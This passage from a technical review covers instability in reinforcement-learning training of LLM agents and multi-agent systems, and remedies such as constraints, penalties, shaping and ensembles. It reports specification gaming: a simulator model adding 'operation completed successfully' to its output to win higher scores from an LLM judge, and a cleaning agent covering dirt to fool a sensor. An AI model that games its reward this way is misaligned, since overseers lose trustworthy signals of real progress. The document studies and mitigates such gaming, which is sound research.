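The models had 0.5 billion parameters for the first three tasks and 3 billion for WebShop. Training lasted 100 to 200 rounds, each with eight starting situations and sixteen attempts per situation. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic to judge attempts instead of comparing them within a group.

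Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the Bandit model reasoned in varied ways about what the names suggested, but later it repeated almost the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training a model on its own output keeps reinforcing the phrases that earned rewards, until the model produces little else.

They tracked the standard deviation of rewards within groups, the average reward, and the size of the updates that the algorithm calculated. With PPO, the changes came at these steps:

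| Task | Standard deviation | Average reward | Sudden jump in update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point around 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near 10 | Collapses near 10 | 110 |

After the jump in update size, the models were unlikely to recover. On Frozen Lake, the standard deviation gave 50 steps' warning of the fall in reward. On Bandit, the reward kept rising for 50 steps after the standard deviation reached its lowest point, so a developer who stopped training at the first warning would have missed that improvement. On Sokoban, the standard deviation gave no advance warning. Three cases are too few to show how reliable the signal is.

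On Frozen Lake, the standard deviation of reward dropped when performance was close to its best, and a collapse followed. Reading variance together with average reward would not have distinguished the coming collapse from mastery. *RAGEN* describes a falling standard deviation both as an early indicator of convergence and as an early warning of collapse.

The missing signal in the GRPO formula cannot fully explain these collapses either. PPO doesn't use that formula, and a missing signal should leave a model unchanged, not make it worse.

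### What drives the model when the signal fades

In a follow-up with many of the same researchers, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, suggest what makes the model worse. Training objectives often include one term that keeps the model close to its original version and another that rewards high policy entropy. These terms act with the same strength on every task. The part of the update that comes from the task's rewards, g_task, is weaker when those rewards vary less:

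size of g_task ≤ C × √Var(R)

where C is a constant. When the variance is low, the other terms dominate and push the model towards reasoning that ignores the task in front of it.

Wang and colleagues call the result template collapse. The model's reasoning no longer depends on the task, but it still varies between attempts, so its entropy can stay high. To detect this, they test how well a piece of reasoning identifies the task it came from. With 64 tasks, generic reasoning would identify the right one 1.6 per cent of the time. In their experiments, this measure fell before the success rate did. Across training runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Even that version leaves most of the differences in success unexplained.

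The inequality assumes an advantage of R_i − mean(R). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the updates under two algorithms, and the task's contribution grew with the reward variance in both.

One experiment tested whether low variance itself harms training by ranking groups of Sokoban attempts by reward variance and training four models, each on a different quarter. The models' success rates, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, were 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent. The big drop was between the second quarter, where variances were at least 1.5, and the third, where they were at most 0.2. Having some variance seems to matter much more than having the most. However, the quarters probably also differed in difficulty, and each had only one training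 run.

Another of their experiments fits the explanation less well. Training on attempts selected from every task to increase the variance raised success from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, even though the measure of how much reasoning depends on the task fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Something other than the loss of that dependence must also affect performance.

A more practical test is whether discarding low-variance groups improves training. With PPO on Frozen Lake, *RAGEN* found that keeping the 75 per cent of tasks with the most variable rewards extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping only half prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. *RAGEN-2* found that the benefit depends on where the variance comes from. As the ice became more slippery, selecting high-variance tasks clearly helped with up to half of the movement random, but the advantage had gone by 80 per cent because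 attempts then earned different rewards mainly through luck.

*RAGEN-2* also found that groups without variance become more common as a model improves and converges. A rising count is therefore normal in successful training, and developers who treat it by itself as a warning will get many false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that if developers select tasks by variance, a capable model might even learn to vary its rewards on purpose.

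### A collapse from overlapping examples

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) links another training failure to the Echo Trap. The team's model simulates agents' environments, for example by predicting what a computer terminal or a search engine will return after an agent's action. A recording of 13 turns can supply 13 training examples, in each of which the model predicts one turn from everything before it. When the team used several turns from each recording, the examples shared long openings and training soon collapsed. Using just one turn from each recording solved the problem.

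The Qwen Team describe this collapse as "related to" the Echo Trap but give no variance figures. The trigger was also different: overlap between separate examples rather than agreement between attempts at the same one. Lack of variety may be the common cause. In *RAGEN*, where the total number of attempts was fixed, making four attempts at each of many tasks led to a success rate of 25.4 per cent on a Sokoban variant with new symbols, compared with 20.2 per cent for 32 attempts at each of a few tasks.

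*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports specification gaming. The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions because the language model judging them gave higher scores when they were included. If every attempt in a group contained such phrases, the rewards would be high and vary little, even though the simulation had not improved.

### Several language models at once

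When language models with different roles train together, calculating the variance separately for each role avoids misleading comparisons between roles. Suppose a solver earns 1 and its critic earns 0 in each of eight attempts. Neither role's rewards vary, so neither can learn anything from comparing its own attempts. But if a program puts all sixteen rewards into one group, the standard deviation is 0.5, every solution has an advantage of 1 and every criticism has an advantage of −1. The solver then learns to repeat everything it did and the critic learns to avoid everything it did, although neither role did better in one attempt than in another.

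When agents share a reward and one agent's choices decide whether the team succeeds, the team's rewards vary, but all the agents receive the same advantages. Group variance then shows that there is something to learn, but not which agent should learn it.

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) monitors teams of language models mainly through their policies. In the standard version, a coordinator sends short instructions to three other models and combines their answers. Several ways of working together may each be stable, and the team may drift between them, so *DICE* adds an entropy bonus to make the team settle on one. Its target is a quantal response equilibrium, the kind of resting point that Q-learning reaches in the theorem of Hussain and colleagues. The amount of exploration can differ between agents and situations, and, as in that theorem, enough exploration guarantees that there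 is only one such equilibrium.

Relying on that guarantee can reduce the reward, as in a small game where two agents earn 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. The theory guarantees a single resting point once the exploration temperature is above 0.425, but Xie and colleagues find that 0.261 is enough in practice. Just above 0.261, each agent chooses left about 97.5 per cent of the time and they earn 0.95 on average. At 0.425, they choose left about 85 per cent of the time and earn 0.75, about a fifth less.

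*DICE* uses four checks during training:

| Check | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness margin | Lowest exploration temperature minus an estimate of how strongly the agents affect one another | Should be above 0 |
| Average best-response gap | Estimated gain from the best available action over the action taken | Stop training below 0.1 |
| Update divergence | Change in the policy since the last update | Warning above 0.05 |
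| Drift | Divergence from the original model | Warning above 0.3 |

The drift check catches slow changes that update divergence can miss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that low values on both are necessary but not sufficient for their stability condition. For most large tasks, they rely on the two divergences because they consider the uniqueness margin too resource-intensive to estimate.

The average best-response gap is easier to calculate than the exact version because it uses a critic's estimates and considers one action at a time. It is a reliable upper bound only if the critic is accurate and training has covered at least 80 per cent of the situations the agents could reach. A suitable threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. Xie and colleagues use 0.1 everywhere, but unless the rewards are rescaled first, that is large when a correct maths answer earns 1 and tiny in a cooking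 game with scores above 100.

They tested several versions of the method on a text form of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. These are averages over five seeds, with the standard deviation of the score:

| Version | Score | Average best-response gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.7 ± 0.4 | 0.031 |
| Same exploration temperature everywhere | 17.1 ± 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Debate between the agents | 15.8 ± 0.9 | 0.089 |
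| No coordinator | 15.2 ± 1.0 | 0.078 |
| No entropy bonus | 14.3 ± 1.2 | 0.127 |

On these averages, the 0.1 rule rejects only the version without an entropy bonus. The debating agents pass, although they score 16 per cent less than the full method. Xie and colleagues found that debating agents settle on policies that keep mixing their actions defensively and never reach the best result. These agents may therefore have converged, as the check indicates.

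Variance across runs follows the more familiar pattern here, with the versions that score worse varying more. The standard deviation without the entropy bonus is three times that of the full method, just short of the 3.1 ratio needed to establish a difference with five seeds each. A developer could therefore have reason to worry about both high variance between runs and low variance within groups in the same project, since the first may mean that training is unreliable and the second that the model has nothing left to compare.

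## Trials of the remedies: constraints, algorithms and reward formulations

When rewards vary widely, practitioners often change the constraints, the algorithm or the reward instead of training for longer. Any of these changes can make rewards steadier, but rewards can also become steadier because agents stop attempting the task. A fair trial therefore compares variance, average return and how well the agents achieve the intended outcome, with and without the change.

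### Forbidding actions

The simplest constraint removes some actions from an agent's choices. A neural network usually gives each action i a score l_i and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(l_i). An action mask, in the form that *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes, multiplies each of these terms by a number m_i:

π(i) = m_i exp(l_i) / Σ m_j exp(l_j)

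where m_i is 1 for an allowed action and practically 0 for a forbidden one. If an agent chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, forbidding the third raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Policy entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.95 bits, although the agent has learned nothing. Anyone who uses entropy to judge convergence should compare it with the maximum for the allowed actions, which is now 1 bit.

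Action masks can make a hard task learnable. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a task in which one agent responds to changing consumption by choosing "on" or "off", and the law limits how often it may choose "off". The mask allows "off" only when predicted consumption is above a threshold. Without the mask, the agent learned no effective policy at any noise level in the study.

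With several agents, blocking bad actions may not be enough. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of agents that all need to leave through the same exit. Banning certain moves might prevent collisions, but it gives the agents no reason to learn to take turns, so they can deadlock. Their returns would then be steady because no agent leaves.

### Penalties with an adjustable price

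Some limits apply to a total, such as the number of collisions in an episode, so no single action is always wrong. The designer then wants the highest expected return J_R for which the expected cost J_C stays at or below a limit d. The usual method combines them in a Lagrangian, which Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, write as

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agents adjust their policies to increase L, while the algorithm adjusts the price:

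new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. If the limit is 2 collisions, the agents average 5, and η is 0.1, the price rises by 0.3. It keeps rising until the agents respect the limit, and it falls if they are more careful than they need to be.

Guarantees for this method depend on assumptions. The analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, assumes that costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every limit with a margin. If no policy can satisfy a limit, the penalty weight for that limit keeps rising indefinitely.

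An adjustable price can also make behaviour less steady. The policy pushes L up and the price pushes it down, so they are like two players in a zero-sum game. Suppose that an agent takes a risky action with probability p, that both its expected reward and its expected cost are p, and that the limit is 0.5. Very small gradient steps then give

dp/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = p − 0.5

Under these equations, p and λ circle the solution, p = 0.5 and λ = 1, and larger steps turn the circles into outward spirals, as in matching pennies. The remedy itself could therefore make an agent swing between cautious and reckless behaviour. Plotting λ alongside the rewards would reveal this.

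The number of constraint multipliers is a design choice. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier during training, which rises when that agent violates its limit. For evaluation, it fixes the multiplier by hand at a range of values, so updates to the multiplier no longer add to the variation in the results.

### A robot that hides the dirt

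A penalty can also target specification gaming directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this with a single agent on a five-by-five grid. Four cells contain dirt and one contains a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts empty or covered cells. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

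Before training any agents, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt and the other always took it to the bin.

| Policy | Final proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Covers dirt | 24.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Delivers dirt | 23.9 ± 0.4 | 3.6 ± 0.5 |

The policy that exploits the proxy reward gets a perfect score with no variance, while the one that doesn't gets a slightly lower proxy reward that varies. Someone who chose between them by higher average or lower variance in proxy reward would pick the policy that exploits it.

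Osei then trained one deep Q-learning agent on the proxy reward and another with a penalty for each unit of dirt that it covered or was still carrying at the end of the episode. The penalty's multiplier stayed fixed at 2, which made this method simpler than the adjustable penalty described above.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
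| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |

The proxy reward did not change, so it gave no sign that the behaviour had improved. These results come from one episode with each final policy, on the one layout where both agents had trained, so they do not show how the penalty affects variance.

The penalty works because the cost captures exactly what the sensor misses. Each unit of dirt that improves the sensor reading ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so over an episode

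gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

Subtracting λ times the cost leaves a training reward of

true reward − (λ − 1) × cost

apart from discounting and a shaping term. Any multiplier above 1 makes hiding dirt unprofitable. (The reported figures don't quite fit together. The grid starts with 20 empty cells, so a final proxy reward of 23 means a gain of 3 for both agents, but Osei's check of the formula gives the unpenalised agent a gain of 2.)

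Discounting weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. The robot earns 1 as soon as it picks up a unit, but the penalty of 2 is applied only at the end. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 14 steps away counts for 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98, so picking up dirt at least that early and never delivering it still gives a higher return than leaving it alone. The robot also has no information about how much time remains. The penalised agent finished holding one undelivered unit. Osei attributes the incomplete result to a policy that had not yet found an efficient route, but the discounted penalty may have contributed.

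It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The penalty seems to have removed the reason to cheat, and the demonstrations seem to have helped the agent discover what to do instead. Testing the penalty, the longer training and the demonstrations separately would show how much each contributed.

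The method also requires the designer to know the loopholes in advance. Osei could write an exact formula for the cost because the difference between what the sensor measured and the true objective was part of the design. A penalty on covering dirt would not stop a robot that had found another way to fool the sensor.

### Constraints on a team

Two trials from 2026 test constraints with several agents. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) add a penalty to an algorithm that learns a simulator of its environment and trains mostly inside it. One of their benchmarks is a set of StarCraft battles, where the team is penalized for losing its own units. They set the size of the penalty from casualties in real episodes, because casualties in the learned simulator may not match those in the real game.

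The algorithm scales its estimates of reward and cost so that each has a standard deviation of 1. A penalty weight of 1 on cost therefore makes the two count equally, whatever their original units. On one StarCraft task, a team trained with this weight had less than half the casualties of a team that ignored cost, and it won more battles. At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles, so a chart of the spread in results could make the worst setting look the most stable.

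On a task where agents jointly control a simulated robot with a speed limit, the automatically adjusted penalty weight rose too slowly to meet a tight limit. With steps ten times larger, it met the limit but reduced the reward, whereas a fixed weight of 1 met the same limit without reducing the reward. Across the StarCraft tasks, the new method had fewer casualties than two existing constrained methods in 23 of 24 comparisons and a higher win rate in 22. However, it met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some casualties, and no method met a limit of zero with the same amount of training.

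In the speed-limit tasks, all three methods kept the robots within the limit, but the new method earned between 2.8 and 12 times as much reward as the others. A robot that barely moves also stays within the limit, so compliance alone is a poor measure of success.

*SafeDiSTL* examines who should pay when a team breaks a rule. Suppose that three robots carry a large object together and it is about to hit an obstacle. One of them needs to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections can conflict and the team gets stuck. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and divide the cost in that proportion:

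cost for robot i = N × (increase in violation) × z_i / Σ z_j

where N is the number of robots and z_i is the sensitivity of the violation to robot i's action. If the sensitivities are 8, 1 and 1 and the violation grows by 1, the robots pay 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is still 1, so the team as a whole pays what it would have paid before.

In the transport task, this method completed the job safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. In a traffic task, it moved 50 to 68 per cent more traffic. It is harder to score well on these measures by doing nothing, because a stationary team completes no deliveries. However, the method needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would affect later events, and many practical systems lack one.

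### Reducing noise in the learning signal

Changing the algorithm can help agents learn more from the same rewards. A centralised critic does this by using information from the whole team during training. Suppose an agent's good action adds 1 to the team's reward, while its partner's behaviour adds 0 or 10 with equal probability, giving a standard deviation of 5. An agent that observes only the total would need about 200 trials of each action before the difference between their average rewards was twice its standard error. A critic that also receives the partner's action as input can subtract the partner's contribution, so one trial of each action is enough.

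The critic reduces the variance of the updates, but not the variance that the partner adds to the rewards. If the partner keeps acting at random, the team's rewards will have a standard deviation of about 5 even after the agent learns to choose perfectly. The critic reduces reward variance only if better updates lead to steadier behaviour, as may have happened in the reinsurance study.

Ensembles reduce another kind of noise. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent five separate estimates of the value of every action. Their method, EMAX, can extend any algorithm that learns such values. It uses the five estimates in three ways:

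- It trains each estimate towards a target based on the average of all five.
- It explores actions whose average value is high or about which the estimates disagree.
- It chooses actions by majority vote when it evaluates the agents.

If each estimate has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of K estimates is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Averaging five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them reduces the variance by 40 per cent, and averaging eight reduces it by only 44 per cent. EMAX keeps the correlation down by giving each estimate different initial weights and different samples of data. Voting helps in a similar way. If each of five estimates independently gave the right action 80 per cent of the time, at least three would be right 94 per cent of the time.

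Schäfer and colleagues tested EMAX with five runs per task. In 11 foraging and warehouse tasks with individual rewards, it raised the final returns of independent deep Q-learning by 185 per cent (a later passage gives 189). In 21 tasks with a shared reward, the results were:

| Algorithm | Increase in final return with EMAX | Tasks where the return rose |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-learning | 60% | 18 of 21 |
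| VDN | 47% | 16 of 21 |
| QMIX | 538% | 20 of 21 |

The increase for QMIX is so large partly because QMIX alone earned no reward on several tasks. These results measure reward, but on the foraging tasks agents earn reward by collecting food, so it matches the intended outcome fairly closely.

Schäfer and colleagues measured stability by averaging the largest 5 per cent of step-to-step increases in the size of the gradient, which determines the update. EMAX lowered this figure for all three algorithms. The reduction was smallest for QMIX because it received no reward on the tasks where it failed to learn, so its updates there were already steady.

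During training on one foraging task, EMAX's disagreement measure was at first similar for all actions. The measure for the lifting action rose above the others once the robots had begun to lift items together some of the time, then fell when they cooperated reliably. It rose because the robots had started to learn the difficult part of the task. A developer who responded to the rise by suppressing exploration could have stopped them from learning that part fully.

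### Allowing for the other agent's learning

Another approach changes the update to account for a partner that is also learning. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* tests it on a task with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger reward if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent must drop the key after using it. The other agent can find the key but never learns that its partner left it.

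None of the algorithms in the study solved the basic task. They included two that use centralised critics, MAPPO and COMA, and three that combine the agents' values, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. Agents trained with any of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With four of these five algorithms, the agents almost stopped dropping the key.

Plain policy-gradient agents began to succeed once they received a record of their own last action, but their success varied widely. MAPPO and other PPO-based algorithms still failed. The study suggests that PPO's clipping may be part of the reason, as Khlifi and colleagues suspected was the case in the foraging game.

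To reduce the variation, the study adds a correction to the usual update. In simplified form, the update becomes

∇log π × Q + Ψ × ∇∇J_c

where Q is the expected return of an action, J_c is the part of the return that comes from the shared reward, and Ψ is a weight. The first term makes rewarding actions more likely. The second uses second derivatives to estimate how the shared reward will change as the partner's policy changes. A "self-correction" version replaces the partner's policy with the agent's own, on the grounds that both should learn the same behaviour, so it needs no access to the partner.

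Success varied least in the self-correction version. Adding an entropy bonus reduced variance only in the earliest episodes. LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's actual policy to predict how the partner will learn, reached a similar median success rate to self-correction but varied more. Reducing variance did not guarantee more success. One version of LOLA varied much less than the standard agents, but both versions had a lower median than the standard agents on the study's overall measure of joint success.

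Self-correction assumes that the designer can separate the shared reward from the individual ones, and its derivation assumes a successful episode. The weight Ψ also grows in size as a policy becomes more certain, because it is 1 divided by the average log probability of the chosen action. Its size is 0.56 for a policy that chooses evenly among six actions, and about 14 for one that chooses a single action 99 per cent of the time. The correction could therefore become very sensitive to errors late in training, when designers usually expect policies to settle.

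### One developer's diagnosis

Published trials usually change one component at a time, but a developer with an unstable system may not know which component is at fault. The blog post *How to stabilize your runs in MARL* (November 2025) describes how one person dealt with this problem in a survival game where agents collect, eat and steal food. Runs with identical settings had very different results, and some collapsed during training.

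The developer began with the measurements of how long agents survived. The program never logged some of the agents that survived a whole episode, and it counted others twice. Omitting survivors can hide progress completely. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and agents that die do so after 200. The true average survival time is 600 steps when half the agents survive and 920 when 90 per cent do, but a program that records only deaths reports 200 in both cases.

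Next, the developer made the system reproducible by fixing every seed and running one environment on a CPU with a deterministic policy. If runs with the same settings still give different results, the cause must be a bug or a remaining source of randomness, not learning. The developer returned to larger experiments only after checking this.

The other two steps changed the training. Agents started from varied situations, which gave them a wider range of experience early on. The developer also replaced the original reward, −1 for dying, after trying many combinations of smaller rewards. The final version gave 1.0 for collecting food, 0.63 for eating it and −0.46 for stealing it, along with four smaller terms. The main measure of performance stayed the same throughout the search, so a combination could not score better just by giving larger rewards.

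In several independent runs, agents trained with the new reward reached high performance in under 25 million steps, without sudden collapses. This is one person's report, and they didn't test each fix separately. The improvement might have come mostly from the new rewards, or some of the original instability might have been an artifact of the logging.

The developer had built the game to study how cooperation emerges, and found that discouraging theft seemed essential for good performance. The new reward's penalty for theft makes the agents more peaceful by design, so their restraint is no longer evidence that cooperation emerged from the need to survive.

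### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

The survival game's extra rewards could have changed which behaviour was best. Potential-based shaping offers a way to guide agents without doing that. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state s, such as minus the distance to a target, and adds to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor. Moving closer to the target earns a bonus and moving away loses it again, so an agent cannot profit by walking in circles. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

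total discounted bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the agent cannot change. This term shifts the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Discounting, which the climate-policy study used to discourage delay, can change which policy is best because it changes how much the agent values later rewards.

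With several agents, shaping adds the same amount to an agent's return whichever policy the agent chooses, so it does not change any best-response gap and preserves every equilibrium. But Ritz and colleagues point out that it can improve or worsen performance, because it affects how agents explore and which equilibrium they reach. In a stag hunt, for example, shaping keeps both the stag and the hare equilibrium. It may lead more runs to one of them, but it cannot guarantee that all runs will reach the same one.

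Shaping also cannot fix specification gaming. If the best policy under the original reward is to hide dirt under a rug, it remains the best policy after shaping, and the agent may find it sooner.

Shaping can change the variance of returns without changing behaviour. Suppose robots start 2 metres from their target in half of all episodes and 10 metres away in the other half. If the potential is minus the distance to the target, shaping adds 2 to the return for near starts and 10 for distant ones. If the original return was the same for both starts, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 4. If the original return was 8 lower for distant starts, the standard deviation falls from 4 to 0.

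### Penalties in a simulated factory

*SAT-MARL* is an early trial of reward design with up to eight agents, each carrying an item between machines in a simulated factory. The agents should finish quickly, use the right machines, stay on the paths and avoid collisions. Ritz and colleagues turned these requirements into a potential and trained the agents on changes in that potential, with ten runs for each setting. However, their penalties are best understood as a new reward, because they removed the original one and there was no original goal for the shaping theorem to preserve. In most experiments they also used different discount factors for shaping and learning.

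The simplest reward gave 5 points for a finished item and deducted 0.1 for every step. Agents trained on it did not converge. Agents that instead received 1 point for each completed task learned to finish but still broke many rules. Adding all the penalties reduced violations. It did not delay teams of four agents, but teams of eight took longer to finish.

A harder test with six agents added an emergency signal, during which all agents had to stop. When all penalties applied from the start, the agents learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their work within the 50-step limit.

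Ritz and colleagues then introduced some of the penalties only after the agents had learned the basic task. In the emergency test, this kept violations low while allowing the agents to finish. It worked less well with VDN in the eight-agent factory, where adding these penalties disrupted learning and the team finished only slightly sooner than when all penalties applied from the start.

The learning curves jumped whenever Ritz and colleagues added penalties, partly because they also increased exploration at the same time. A moving measure of variance would rise at these points too, correctly indicating that the policies were changing, but the cause would be the training schedule. Removing the new penalties to smooth the curve would mean no longer training the agents to avoid the penalized behavior.

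### Four rewards for the same robots

*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* compares rewards built up one term at a time. Two aerial robots and one ground robot search for three targets in a 10-metre square. With every reward, a safety filter checks each robot's planned movement and slows or stops it if it might lead to a collision.

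| Design | What it rewards | Training reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Getting closer to the nearest target | Stays near zero | Stays high |
| R2 | The same, plus 10 for reaching a target | Converges steadily | Falls quickly |
| R3 | The same as R2, minus 8 for a collision | Converges steadily | Falls quickly |
| R4 | The same as R3, plus a bonus for varied messages | Highest, with more variance | Falls quickly |

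The study classed R1 as unconverged because entropy stayed high, but R1's rewards would have been small even if it had converged. Ignoring discounting, a robot's rewards for approaching a target add up to the distance it has gained, which cannot exceed its starting distance of a few metres. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward moving away, presumably because of a misprint.) Entropy and the number of targets reached are therefore better evidence of R1's failure than its low reward.

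R4's high reward is equally hard to interpret. R4 gives a robot a bonus of 0.1 for each other robot whose message is completely unlike its own, so a robot can earn up to 0.2 per step. Over a 100-step evaluation episode, that adds up to 20, as much as reaching two targets. The robots could therefore earn more under R4 without reaching more targets, and some of the additional variance could come from the messages.

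The study also ran each team in 200 new environments, which allows a fairer comparison. Teams trained with R2, R3 and R4 usually reached one or two of the three targets, while those trained with R1 did much worse. Although R2 and R3 had steadier rewards in training, their results varied considerably between the new environments, which the study interprets as a lack of robustness. It does not make the same criticism of R4, whose reward varied more in training.

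### Changing the reward to find a better outcome

Sometimes agents settle reliably on an outcome that is worse for everyone. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, study a stag hunt in which both hunters get 4 if they hunt stag together and 1 if they both hunt hare. A hunter who chooses hare while the other chooses stag gets 3, and the abandoned partner receives a penalty c. They prove that if the hunters start from random policies, the chance that policy-gradient learning finds the stag equilibrium is at most

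1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

where ε is 1/(1 − c) for these rewards. With c = −5, the chance is at most 27 per cent. With c = −100, it is at most 2 per cent. Almost every run then ends with both players hunting hare, and the results look very consistent.

Tang and colleagues train agents on many altered versions of the reward, test the resulting policies in the original game, and continue training the best ones there. In some altered games, hunting the stag is much less risky, so agents learn to do it easily. If the altered payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1, the probability of finding the stag equilibrium within ten attempts is at least 99.4 per cent.

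A remedy that works only some of the time can increase the variance considerably. If a proportion p of runs ends at 4 and the rest at 1, the variance across runs is 9p(1 − p):

| Runs that end with stag | Average reward | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 98% | 3.94 | 0.18 |

Raising the success rate from 2 to 50 per cent makes the variance almost 13 times as large, and the variance returns to its original value only at 98 per cent. A researcher who accepted only changes that reduced variance would reject the increase to 50 per cent, although it more than doubles the average reward.

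The method also worked in more complex games, including a two-player version of *Agar.io*, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In a setting with no penalty for losing mass, a group of standard policy-gradient agents earned 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 over three seeds, and never cooperated. With reward randomisation and further training, agents earned 8.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and cooperated about twice per episode.

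The method uses the original reward to choose which policies to keep, so it works only if that reward reflects what the designer wants. If the reward contains a loophole, the search might find the best way to exploit it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this weakness by training a policy against a set of plausible proxy rewards that correlate with the true one, which makes a flaw in any single proxy harder to exploit.

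### Comparing variance before and after

Scale also matters in the *Agar.io* results, where the standard deviation rose from 0.2 to 0.3 but fell from 6 to 3 per cent of the average reward. With only three seeds, neither difference is reliable. Dividing by the average reward corrects for the scale of the rewards, as it would in the Brazilian oil simulation, but not for a constant bonus. Adding 100 to every return would leave the standard deviation unchanged but make the percentage much smaller. Neither measure therefore allows a fair comparison between agents trained on different rewards.

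Penalties create the same difficulty within a single run. If R is the task return and C the cost, the variance of the penalised return is

Var(R − λC) = Var(R) + λ²Var(C) − 2λCov(R, C)

Suppose that R has a variance of 4, C has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. If the penalty weight λ rises from 0 to 2, the variance of the penalised return R − λC doubles from 4 to 8, even if the agents behave exactly as before. Plotting R and C separately removes the effect of the weight.

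Tang and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best strategy unchanged in theory but can strongly affect the stability of training in practice. A designer who adds several bonuses may therefore improve or damage learning simply by making the total reward larger. To separate the effect of the new terms from that of their size, the designer can train another team of agents on the original reward, scaled to have a similar spread.

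To compare the two versions, researchers can freeze the policies from each and run them from the same starting states, scoring both teams with the original reward and a measure of the intended outcome. That measure has to include useful work as well as harm avoided. Counting only casualties would favour the StarCraft team that refused to fight, and counting only rule violations would favour the factory agents that never finished. A remedy can also improve the outcome but fall short of the goal, as when random timing lowered the pricing agents' prices but left them above the competitive level.
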